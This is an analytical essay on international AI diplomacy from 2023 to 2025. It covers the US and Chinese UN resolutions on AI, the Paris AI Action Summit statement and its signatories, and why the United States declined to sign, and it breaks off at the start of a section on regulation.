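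China made a similar choice that September at a separate Seoul summit on the military use of AI. According to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*, China had endorsed a modest "call to action" at the first of these meetings, in The Hague in 2023, but opted out of the Seoul blueprint. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said the first year had been about creating a shared understanding and that governments were now "getting more towards action".

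Twice in four months, China declined the more practical follow-up to a text it had accepted. Two cases are weak evidence, and governments are particularly guarded about their armed forces. But both refusals are better explained by an objection to the commitments, or to who was setting them, than by an objection to the idea that AI should serve everyone. China had accepted "for the good of all" in November 2023 and used a close variant in its own UN resolution six weeks after Seoul.

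### The American resolution

A General Assembly resolution expresses the position of the UN's member states but does not bind them. Countries can sponsor a draft before the Assembly considers it. If no country then asks for a vote, the Assembly's president declares the resolution adopted, and it counts as the decision of all 193 members. Sponsoring a draft is therefore a clearer sign of support than staying silent when it is adopted.

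The American draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), had 55 sponsors on 11 March and 123 ten days later. China was among the late sponsors whose names a UN official read out just before the Assembly adopted the text, according to the meeting record (UN General Assembly, 2024).

Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, told the Assembly that her government had worked on the resolution with more than 120 countries and that it built on initiatives including the Bletchley Declaration. She said AI posed "existential, universal challenges" and ended by calling for its use "for the good of all people". She also called the wide consensus the most "quietly radical" thing about the resolution.

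In the text, governments resolve to bridge the "digital divides" between and within countries. They call for helping developing countries get internet connections, computing power, technical skills and money. They encourage each other to test AI systems before release, protect privacy and label AI-generated content, but "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities.

Thomas-Greenfield limited what the United States was agreeing to on technology transfer, the resolution's most expensive item. Poorer countries have long asked richer ones for access to the knowledge and equipment needed to make things themselves. The resolution supports such transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which, she told the Assembly, "the United States understands to mean a voluntary basis". The United States could therefore promise to share AI's benefits with everyone and still decide what to share.

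Adoption without a vote can also hide reservations. Mexico, which did not sponsor the resolution, tried to explain its position after the Assembly had adopted it. The president ruled that the request had come too late, and Mexico's representative could only state for the record that her country had asked in time.

In *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, Viviana Munoz Tellez (2024) of the South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries, thought the resolution too optimistic. She wrote that it recognises some risks, "though not sufficiently". She was concerned about future systems that might be able to take control, and called their risks "difficult to even conceive". Ministers had described similar risks in Seoul two months before her article, in the text that China did not sign.

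### The Chinese resolution

China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is about helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to develop and use AI. In it, the Assembly endorses "the principle of artificial intelligence for good for all" and emphasises that countries should have "equal opportunities" in AI, from design to use. Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice-minister, had made much the same demand at Bletchley.

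The Chinese negotiators accepted a good deal of American language. The resolution reaffirms the one adopted in March and repeats "safe, secure and trustworthy". Technology transfer is again on mutually agreed terms. At Bletchley, Wu had called for open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. The resolution notes the benefits and "potential risks" of open-source AI. It also pairs equal opportunity with respect for intellectual property, which is very important to companies that own advanced technology. The member states held four rounds of consultations, according to Xinhua's report in China Daily, *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024).

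UN General Assembly records list both the United States and the UK as additional sponsors of the Chinese resolution. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all but Rwanda had sponsored the American resolution, and all but India and the Philippines sponsored the Chinese one. Those two countries have territorial disputes with China, which may have made them reluctant to support its resolution, although neither blocked it. Russia and Iran sponsored only the Chinese resolution.

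Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, afterwards called the two resolutions complementary and said China was "very appreciative of the positive role that the U.S. has played" (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). At the same press briefing, he attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier, on 21 June, to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. He said it would "divide the world" over the standards and rules for AI.

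Fu also tied the complaint to a paragraph of the resolution that calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. He said that American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment. The United States had just sponsored this paragraph and presumably read it differently. Since the paragraph names no country or policy, Washington could support it and keep the investment rule.

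The episode resembles Bletchley, where China and the United States agreed on a declaration two weeks after Washington tightened its chip controls. The two countries remained economic rivals throughout 2024, but each still sponsored the other's text.

### Why agreement held at the UN

The two resolutions asked for very little. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* points out that the US-led one set goals and principles but did not create rules, begin work on a treaty or propose an international body to govern AI. The China-led one asked the UN secretary-general to report, "within existing resources", on the difficulties that developing countries face, and this was about its only task with a deadline.

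Both texts also leave out military uses of AI, where agreement was harder. The legal analysis compares the March resolution with a declaration on military AI that the United States had drafted on its own. That declaration was also non-binding, but only 54 countries had backed it. Neither UN resolution mentions thresholds for severe risk or ties governments to a network of safety institutes.

Light commitments cannot be the whole explanation, because the ministers' statement in Seoul also committed its signatories to little. The United States and China also had more to gain in New York, where each had a resolution to pass and wanted the other's support, though there is no evidence of an explicit bargain. In Seoul, China attended only half of a summit hosted by others and had no text of its own that needed support.

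The United States and China were also competing for the same audience. Most UN members are developing countries, and a government that opposed a resolution on sharing AI with them would have lost goodwill. Both powers presented their resolutions as proof of leadership. Thomas-Greenfield claimed the Assembly had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us", and Xinhua celebrated China's "pivotal role". Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* described a "diplomatic win for Beijing". Universal-benefit wording can therefore be a product of rivalry, because two governments trying to lead the world on AI both have a reason to promise it to everyone.

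China had a further reason to prefer the UN, where it has the same vote as every other member and a large group of developing countries often shares its positions. Fu called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" and wanted it to play the central role in governing AI. The resolution does not go that far. It supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in "international development cooperation", a long-standing UN activity, and gives it no authority over AI.

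China had signed at Bletchley, outside the UN and as the guest of an American ally, so the choice of forum matters less than Fu's remarks suggest. China more likely accepted the other texts and declined the one in Seoul because the others carried lighter commitments and it was in a better position to negotiate them. The evidence does not show which of these reasons mattered more.

### From resolutions to institutions

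China kept using the universal wording that autumn. During the General Assembly's annual debate in September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi introduced a plan to help other countries build up their AI capacity, at a meeting China organised with Zambia. Its English title was *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024). "For good and for all" also appears twice in the Bletchley Declaration, though the British had used the phrase mostly about safety rather than development. Chinese officials may or may not have borrowed it from there.

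On 22 September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation. The Assembly had first refused to consider an amendment from Russia. One of the Compact's five objectives is to improve the international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity".

In the Compact, governments committed to creating, within the UN, an independent scientific panel to assess AI's risks and opportunities and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. The UN settled the details in 2025, giving the panel 40 experts. Both were designed to inform and discuss, with no power to regulate companies or governments.

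This was nevertheless a stronger form of the claim that everyone should have a say in AI, because every UN member could take part in the dialogue, including the many not invited to Bletchley or Seoul. The United States, China and the UK all accepted that arrangement in September 2024. The Biden administration left office four months later.

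## Paris, February 2025: what the statement said and who signed it

France held the third AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House. The summit's main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Olson, in *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, counted only 799 words in it. Sixty-one countries eventually signed, including China but not the United States or the UK. That was more than twice as many as had signed at Bletchley.

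The Paris statement contains a universal phrase at least as sweeping as Bletchley's, but it concerns public-interest AI rather than safety. The statement leaves out nearly everything governments had previously agreed about the dangers of frontier AI.

### A wider agenda

The French organisers chose five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was not one of them. More than 800 companies, researchers, public bodies and campaign groups had taken part in preparatory groups since the summer of 2024, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*. The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* says that people around the world "do not want to be passive consumers" of AI services and want a part in designing and governing them.

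France also wanted investment. On the eve of the summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of domestic and foreign investment in French AI. Hersey (2025), in *Is the all-action Paris AI summit more about France*, quotes his adviser Claire Vernet-Garnier telling reporters, "We're not theorizing about AI." She wanted to show businesses that they needed to adopt AI. Hersey thought the event looked set to "serve France and Europe first".

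### Six priorities and few promises

In the text that the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, governments affirm six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation to thrive and avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that are good for workers and labour markets
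- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

The most concrete measure is a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", meant to support shared data, open models, computing power and training. It launched at the summit as Current AI. The French government, Google, Salesforce and several foundations were among those who provided the first $400 million, according to Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025). That was about four times the value of the Africa programme that Britain and its partners had announced at Bletchley, but Macron's investment figure was about 280 times the platform's $400 million. The platform's founding members were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The other signatories did not have to contribute anything.

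Governments welcomed an observatory, run with the International Energy Agency, to study AI's energy use. They noted that no earlier summit had discussed the subject. They also recognised the need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on workplaces and training.

The French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), a separate pledge for companies, was more specific about jobs than the governments' statement. Companies that sign it commit to involving workers' representatives in decisions about AI, protecting workers from misuse of digital surveillance and requiring AI suppliers to respect labour standards, including living wages for people who prepare training data. A working group was to propose ways of measuring their progress by September 2025, while the governments' statement has no comparable deadline.

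Governments also reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN's scientific panel and its global dialogue on AI governance. All UN members had accepted both in the Global Digital Compact five months earlier, so the reaffirmation added political support but no new obligation. "We will" appears only once in the statement, where the signatories promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency.

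### "Of all, for all and by all"

The statement's universal-benefit wording comes at the end of the passage on the public-interest platform, which is supposed to help build AI that advances "the public interest of all, for all and by all". At Bletchley, governments had used "for the good of all" to introduce a demand that AI be safe. The Paris wording concerned access to the data, computing power, skills and money needed to make AI.

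"By all" also goes further than any of the Bletchley phrases, since it suggests that everyone should help to build AI as well as benefit from it. In *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" and similarly called for AI "shaped by all of humanity, for all of humanity". He wanted every country to have a voice through the UN dialogue, and poorer countries to get help building their own systems. A platform with nine founding members was a small start towards those goals.

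"For all" appears a second time where the statement says that governments want AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, "taking into account international frameworks for all". It is unclear whether the frameworks or the AI should be for everyone. The French president's office moved the words in its *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), so that AI itself should be "ouverte à tous", or open to everyone. Perhaps a negotiator had inserted the clause about frameworks into a phrase that originally ended "trustworthy for all". The statement was signed by 61 governments, which suggests that they did not examine the universal wording very closely.

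### The missing risks

The Paris statement does not mention any of the main concerns about frontier AI from the previous two summits.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Paris statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Defined; the main subject | Discussed throughout | Not mentioned |
| Extreme harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe" risks, including chemical and biological weapons | Not mentioned |
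| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Models that evade human oversight | Not mentioned |
| Risk thresholds | None | Proposals hoped for before the French summit | Not mentioned |

The signatories name no risks except those to information integrity. They praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on safety and write that AI's benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", but they do not explain what people need to be kept safe from.

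The statement also does not mention the International AI Safety Report, as Knott pointed out in *Paris AI Summit summary*. The countries at Bletchley had commissioned the report, and 96 scientists contributed to it under Yoshua Bengio. It came out just before the summit, so negotiators could hardly have discussed its findings in detail, but they could have welcomed it in a sentence. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the organisers "relegated" discussion of the report to a back room. At a side event, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, told Bengio that the report was "very, very long". She had read the first 100 pages of a 400-page translation.

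### What became of the Seoul thresholds

Ministers from 27 countries, including France, said in Seoul that they hoped to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. The Paris statement doesn't include any such proposals, explain why they are missing or set a new date for them. Transformer had reported the omission from a leaked draft the week before. Because the ministers had described the proposals only as an "ambition", no government could accuse another of breaking a commitment.

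The companies did more. CSIS reported that many of those that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so. According to Hersey, three more signed the Seoul commitments the week before the summit. But RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* criticised the official programme for having no session to follow up on these promises. Other organisations hastily arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around Paris.

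Governments were supposed to work out the point at which risks became severe, but by February 2025 only the companies' part of the work was visible. Each company could therefore decide for itself what counted as too dangerous, because governments had no shared definition to compare its answer with.

### How the text became weaker

The French were more ambitious at first. Hersey (2024), in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*, described a December draft of the closing statement that envisaged an international consensus on how to govern AI and a new global forum with contributions from the OECD and the network of national AI safety institutes. The final text contains neither, and governments looked to the UN for a dialogue instead.

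In an early draft, governments also committed to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. In the final version they only "note" those promises, as Hersey (2025) pointed out in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*. The final version also no longer mentions the network of safety institutes. Monitoring would have taken few resources and shown which companies had kept their word.

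The universal wording also became weaker. The French labour ministry's pledge, whose file name dates it to 31 January, quotes the summit's declaration as though governments had already adopted it. In the quoted passage, governments hope to make society fairer by "ensuring equitable access to the benefits of AI for all people". The final statement has no such wording about equitable access, so the ministry was probably quoting an older draft. "Ensuring" access would have been a much stronger promise than the priority that replaced it, "promoting AI accessibility". The older wording's aim to "close all digital divides" was also weakened to "bridge" them.

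*Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that negotiators had again scaled back the text on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance, and had made the UN more prominent and the OECD less so. Most of the cuts must have come before 30 January, the date on the draft that Transformer published, because that draft is almost identical to the final text. The main additions after that draft were the number of countries and some footnotes, one of which names the platform's founding members.

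The Council of the European Union's 7 February copy of the statement mentions a "mapping" of AI governance that is not in the final text. The term refers to seven months of work by a group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The group's Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, described the aim as a "cartography" of the field in their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

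Trump's officials inherited a text that the Biden administration had helped draft, according to Axios. The French may have hoped that weaker wording would attract more signatures, but the United States and the UK did not sign.

### Who signed

The Élysée changed the list of signatories at least twice. The first list from its press service, dated 11 February, numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice. It also has 15 organisations, among them the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and the Paris university Sciences Po. Another version with the same date replaces the second Estonia with Cambodia and keeps only two organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Élysée said that more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). By 13 February the list had 61 countries, the EU and the African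 Union Commission, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025).

The Élysée's latest list also has 61 countries. It adds Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Moldova to the earlier 58 and drops South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the Vatican.

Forty of the 61 signatories were not among the original Bletchley countries. But 21 of the 40 are EU members, and the EU had already signed on their behalf at Bletchley, so the count of 40 overstates the growth in support. The number of African countries rose from three to eight, a clearer sign that France had brought in countries that were not invited to Bletchley.

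Seven of Bletchley's 28 countries are missing from the latest list of Paris signatories: the United States, the UK, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. All seven had signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. The three Bletchley countries absent from the Seoul list, Brazil, Ireland and China, all signed in Paris.

The United States and Britain gave reasons for not signing. Vice-President JD Vance used his speech to warn against excessive regulation, while the British government wanted more clarity on global governance and national security. None of the other five countries is known to have explained its absence. They probably did not object to universal-benefit wording itself, since all five had sponsored the American resolution at the UN in 2024, and all but the Philippines had sponsored the Chinese one. Some may have followed the United States, with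 which all five have close security ties, although Japan, South Korea and Australia are also close American allies and they signed. Some of the five may instead have sent nobody with the authority to agree to a text.

The United Arab Emirates is the strangest case because it was on the first list but later disappeared. It had no obvious quarrel with the hosts. On 6 February it had signed an agreement with France that included a one-gigawatt AI complex on French soil, as Akin's *UAE and French signed UAE-France Framework for Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes. The Emirati state news agency's report, published in Aletihad's *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025), names China, France and India as signatories but not the Emirates. The government may have changed its mind, or French officials may have listed it by mistake, which is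 plausible given that Estonia was listed twice.

China's signature fits its earlier behaviour. In Seoul, China had declined to endorse thresholds and a bigger government role in evaluating frontier models, and the Paris statement contains neither. China could accept a text about access for developing countries and a role for the UN without changing anything it was doing. Macron had also invited Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to a private meeting.

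### Was the statement too weak?

Much of the criticism came from people worried about extreme risks. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, urged countries not to sign because it found the statement vague and unambitious. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, objected that the draft "fails to even mention these risks", according to Free Malaysia Today's *World leaders seek elusive common ground at Paris AI summit* (2025). Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the statement contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI. Bengio spent the week at side events, discussing frontier-model risks that governments had left out of their text.

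Others thought the statement fell short of its own aims. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called it "not strong enough" and wanted governments to create incentives for making AI work safely, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* (2025). Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute in New York, supported the idea of AI in the public interest but feared that the "false urgency of the global AI arms race" would eclipse it, because governments were courting AI companies in private (*Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*). Their fear gained some support within hours of the summit's close, when the European Commission, which had just announced a $206 billion investment plan, dropped its proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

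The hosts did not accept that they had neglected anything important. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". Macron argued at the close that people would trust AI if governments balanced regulation with innovation. Modi, who co-chaired the summit, wanted to "democratize technology" through open-source systems. He acknowledged that some people feared machines more intelligent than humans, but said "no one holds the key to our collective future" except humans.

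Bouverot's argument is weak. Nine months earlier, her government had signed a statement in Seoul that described models evading human oversight as a potential severe risk, and the new safety report treated such dangers as a serious subject. She could reasonably have called the evidence uncertain, but not nonexistent.

Modi's emphasis on access is easier to defend, because many countries had little influence over frontier models and more immediate needs for data, computing power and trained staff. eTrade for all, a development partnership, published a commentary calling the summit a success for moving the debate from Bletchley's focus on risk towards innovation and the public good. A signatory could also see the Paris text as an addition to the earlier ones, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) describes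 it as building on Bletchley and Seoul.

Governments could have discussed access without dropping safety. In Seoul, ministers from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and two dozen other countries had covered both in the same text. The French could have kept a paragraph on severe risks alongside the new platform, although some countries might then have refused to sign.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to concentrate on AI's risks and economic effects, but also on the "need for democracies to keep the lead". Stronger wording on safety would therefore not necessarily have been more universal, and China could hardly have signed a statement that also met his last demand.

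## Why the United States did not sign in Paris

The United States gave no official reason on the day for declining the Paris statement, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters, and no later explanation has emerged. The evidence of its motives is indirect and consists of the orders Donald Trump signed in his first week as president, Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit, and what unnamed officials told reporters.

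On that evidence, the administration disliked the statement's support for the UN and its wording on inclusion and the environment. Rivalry with China shaped part of Vance's speech but was not among the reported reasons for not signing, and neither was opposition to AI serving everyone.

### The three weeks before the summit

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump takes office and revokes President Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
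| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme |
| 23 January | Trump signs a new order on American leadership in AI |
| 27 January | Shares in the chip designer Nvidia fall 17% |
| 10 February | The summit opens, with American officials unlikely to sign |
| 11 February | Vance speaks, and the United States stays off the list |

Three weeks before France asked the United States to sign a text with "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title, Trump repealed Biden's AI order. It was one of 78 Biden actions he revoked in *Executive Order 14148* (2025), along with orders on Covid vaccinations for federal workers and sanctions in the West Bank. Trump did not discuss AI in the preamble. He wrote that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) policies had "corrupted" American institutions, and that "climate extremism" had driven up inflation and overburdened businesses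 with regulation. He also told agencies to take immediate steps against DEI.

Three days after the repeal, Trump issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Only one country can be dominant, so this comes close to framing AI as a race, although the order does not mention China. Trump listed "human flourishing" among the purposes of dominance, alongside economic competitiveness and national security. He also wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Officials had 180 days to write an action plan, and in the meantime they were to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy.

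This left the administration without a detailed AI policy when the Paris summit opened. Axios noted that the administration was still asking the public for ideas about a national strategy. The action plan did not appear until July.

Trump announced Stargate, a private investment plan run as a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, at the White House. Free Malaysia Today's report from the summit put the plan at $500 billion, more than four times the French investments that President Macron announced in Paris.

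DeepSeek's R1 was a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Anyone could download it for free. It performed well at what seemed to be a much lower cost than its American competitors, and investors began to question how many expensive chips AI companies would need. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that Nvidia's share price had risen more than tenfold in two years before it dropped. The model also raised doubts about whether American chip controls could keep Chinese companies far behind.

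Trump had signed both orders and announced Stargate before the market fell, so his administration did not adopt the aim of dominance out of panic about DeepSeek. Vance, however, spoke two weeks after the fall, to an audience that knew about it.

### Vance's speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on the second day of the summit, in his first speech abroad as vice-president. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he did not mention the Paris statement, the UN or climate change. News reports, including Hallam's, have nonetheless used the speech to explain the refusal.

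Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". The New York Times, in *Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I* (2025), saw this as a deliberate break with the first summit, at Bletchley, and with the speech Kamala Harris gave in London the same week as that summit. Vance thought that governments were usually too cautious about new technology. He said the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. Near the end he said that not all safety concerns "go out the window", "but focus matters".

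Vance argued that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing" a very promising technology, but he did not deny the dangers named in the Bletchley Declaration. His argument can hardly explain why the United States refused to sign, because the French had already removed those dangers from the Paris statement. CSIS thought the administration clearly agreed with Macron's move away from rights and risks and towards opportunity. Writing in *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed the statement as a shift away from the "AI safety" rhetoric of Bletchley.

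#### Regulation

Vance's longest argument was that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". He thought it would deter innovators from taking risks and burden small companies with legal costs. He said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had led some firms to block European users. In his view, large companies could cope with such rules and might even want them. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent.

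This is a reasonable worry about a law like the GDPR, which covers companies of every size. It applies less well to the safety policies that governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul, which targeted the few companies building the most capable models. A start-up using someone else's model would not have had to test whether the model could help make biological weapons.

Vance also objected to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, which he said policed "so-called misinformation". He was troubled by reports that some foreign governments planned to put more pressure on American technology companies, and said that America "cannot and will not accept that". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation. Macron disagreed at the same summit, saying "We need these rules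 for AI to move forward", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

Yet Vance did not reject international rules altogether. He called for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it.

#### American leadership

Vance promised that the administration would keep American AI "the gold standard" worldwide and make the United States the "partner of choice" for other countries. He also said it would ensure that the most powerful systems were built in the United States with American chips. He claimed the country already had every component it needed, but his list included the design of advanced chips and not their manufacture, most of which took place in Taiwan.

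Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute called Vance's speech "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration. That is fair on safety and regulation, but less so on American leadership. Although the two administrations disagreed about what the American model should be, Harris had wanted domestic policy to serve as a model for the world, and Vance invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations".

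#### Ideological bias

Vance accused governments, businesses and nonprofits of using AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas". His examples were image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers in the First World War as women. He promised that AI systems developed in America would be free from ideological bias and never restrict citizens' free speech.

He did not explain how the government would keep this promise without regulating what AI companies build. But the passage is the closest he came to making the complaint about "inclusive" AI that reporters attributed to his delegation.

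#### Authoritarian partners

Vance told the summit that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda. He promised to protect American chips and to work with allies to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. He also warned other governments to be wary of cheap, subsidised technology from such regimes, saying that a partnership with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

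His examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, which Chinese companies export widely, but he did not name China, whose vice-premier was due to speak at the same session. He also said that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product", which may have been a criticism of DeepSeek's free model.

The substance of the US position was familiar from the Biden years, when the United States restricted chip exports to China. At Bletchley, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had wanted to keep dangerous AI out of "the wrong hands". In Paris, Vance used the same phrase about the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which his French hosts had let him hold.

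#### Workers and other countries

Vance predicted, without offering evidence, that AI would make people more productive and "never replace human beings". He promised that American workers would have a say in major federal decisions and could expect higher wages and better benefits. He added that governments, businesses and labour organisations had an obligation to empower workers "all over the world".

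Vance's offer to other countries was friendly but vague. "America wants to partner with all of you," he said, and he hoped that AI would improve "the wellbeing of our nations and their peoples". He did not mention a fund, a training programme or shared computing power. Other countries would benefit mainly by buying and using American technology.

### What American officials reportedly objected to

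Several reporters heard about American objections from unnamed sources. On the first day of the summit, sources told Axios that the United States was unlikely to sign the current draft. The same day, according to RUSI, The Times reported that Washington had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity), AI's environmental impact or the UN. The Times also reported in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* that the administration had opposed the language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

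The Financial Times article *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* had the source closest to the negotiations, an official who was present for the talks and whose country signed. The official said the Americans were put off by language about multilateralism, meaning cooperation among many governments through shared institutions.

CSIS adds diversity to the list of reported US objections, and DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025) mentions the headline wording, environmental costs and the UN. Both use the word "reportedly", so they may be repeating newspaper reports rather than confirming them. RUSI described the role of the diversity wording as "widely speculated".

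| Reported objection | What the statement contains |
|---|---|
| Existential risk | Nothing |
| Environmental impact | A priority on making AI sustainable "for people and the planet", and an observatory on AI's energy use |
| The UN | Support for the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue |
| Multilateralism | A priority on strengthening international cooperation on governance |
| "Inclusive and sustainable" | Both words in the title and among the priorities |

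France met only one of these reported demands. It probably didn't do so to satisfy the United States, since Macron's envoy for the summit had already dismissed catastrophic risks.

Negotiators gave the UN a more prominent place in the text around the time that Trump took office. By 7 February, the EU's member states had approved the text, and the Council of the European Union was circulating it as the version "to be adopted" in Paris. The French would probably have had to reopen that approval to remove the references to the UN or rename the statement. American officials may have raised their objections too late, but it is unclear when they first did so.

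### Rivalry with China

The evidence that the United States refused to sign because of its rivalry with China is indirect. The Financial Times linked the harder American stance to the contest with China and the shock of DeepSeek, and Vance spent part of his speech on authoritarian regimes. But if the rivalry were the reason, American officials should have complained that the statement would help China or been reluctant to sign alongside it, and none of their reported objections mentions either concern.

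In the January draft, governments favoured open AI models, which could support the case. DeepSeek's R1 was an open model, so this endorsement might have helped DeepSeek against American companies that kept their models closed. But the American company Meta also released open models, and no source mentions openness as a problem.

A larger difficulty with this explanation is that rivalry with China had not stopped the United States from signing before. The Biden administration signed at Bletchley and later sponsored China's UN resolution, each time within weeks of moving to restrict Chinese technology. In 2026, after Paris, the United States and China endorsed the same text in New Delhi. Rivalry can also be a reason to sign, since both countries want the support of developing countries. By refusing in Paris, the United States let China look more cooperative.

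### Dislike of international oversight

An administration that disliked international oversight would object to the passages on the UN and governance, even if it liked the rest of the text. The official at the talks described such objections, and The Times reported the one about the UN.

The refusal to sign also fits what Trump was doing elsewhere. On 20 January he ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. On 4 February, a week before Vance's speech, he ordered a review of American membership of all international organisations.

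The oversight in the Paris statement was very weak, however, because the UN panel and dialogue had no power to regulate anyone. The United States had also accepted both in September 2024. The administration must therefore have objected to the principle of oversight, or to where such bodies might lead, rather than to an immediate loss of control. American officials openly attacked global governance of AI at the UN later in 2025, which supports this reading.

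The United States probably did not object to international texts in general, since the first Trump administration had endorsed the OECD's principles on AI in 2019. The United States has great influence in the OECD but only one vote among 193 in the UN General Assembly.

### Diversity and climate wording

The reports are consistent with domestic politics being the reason. If it was, American officials would have objected to particular words even where those words committed them to nothing, and they would have started objecting only after Trump took office. The Biden administration had helped to draft the statement, and Trump had begun his presidency by attacking DEI and climate policy.

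This explanation also accounts for why Trump's officials accepted "inclusive growth" and "sustainable development" in the 2019 OECD principles. By 2025, similar words had become associated with programmes that Trump had promised to end.

In the January draft of the Paris statement, "diversity" refers to the AI ecosystem and to languages, while "inclusive" describes AI itself, the summit's approach and discussions about governance. Only a reference to gender equality relates closely to the American argument over DEI. But an American official who signed would have had to explain these differences in meaning at home, and would have gained very little in return.

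Before the summit, Transformer doubted that the Trump administration would sign a statement with such a focus on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. Herbie Bradley, one of the draft's critics, told Transformer that signing a similar final text would not be in the new administration's interests. Their forecast was correct, but the refusal doesn't prove that this wording was the reason, because the United States could also have refused over the UN. Worldcrunch agreed that the wording was out of step with the administration's vocabulary, but thought the real problem was "the worldview".

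### Opposition to regulation

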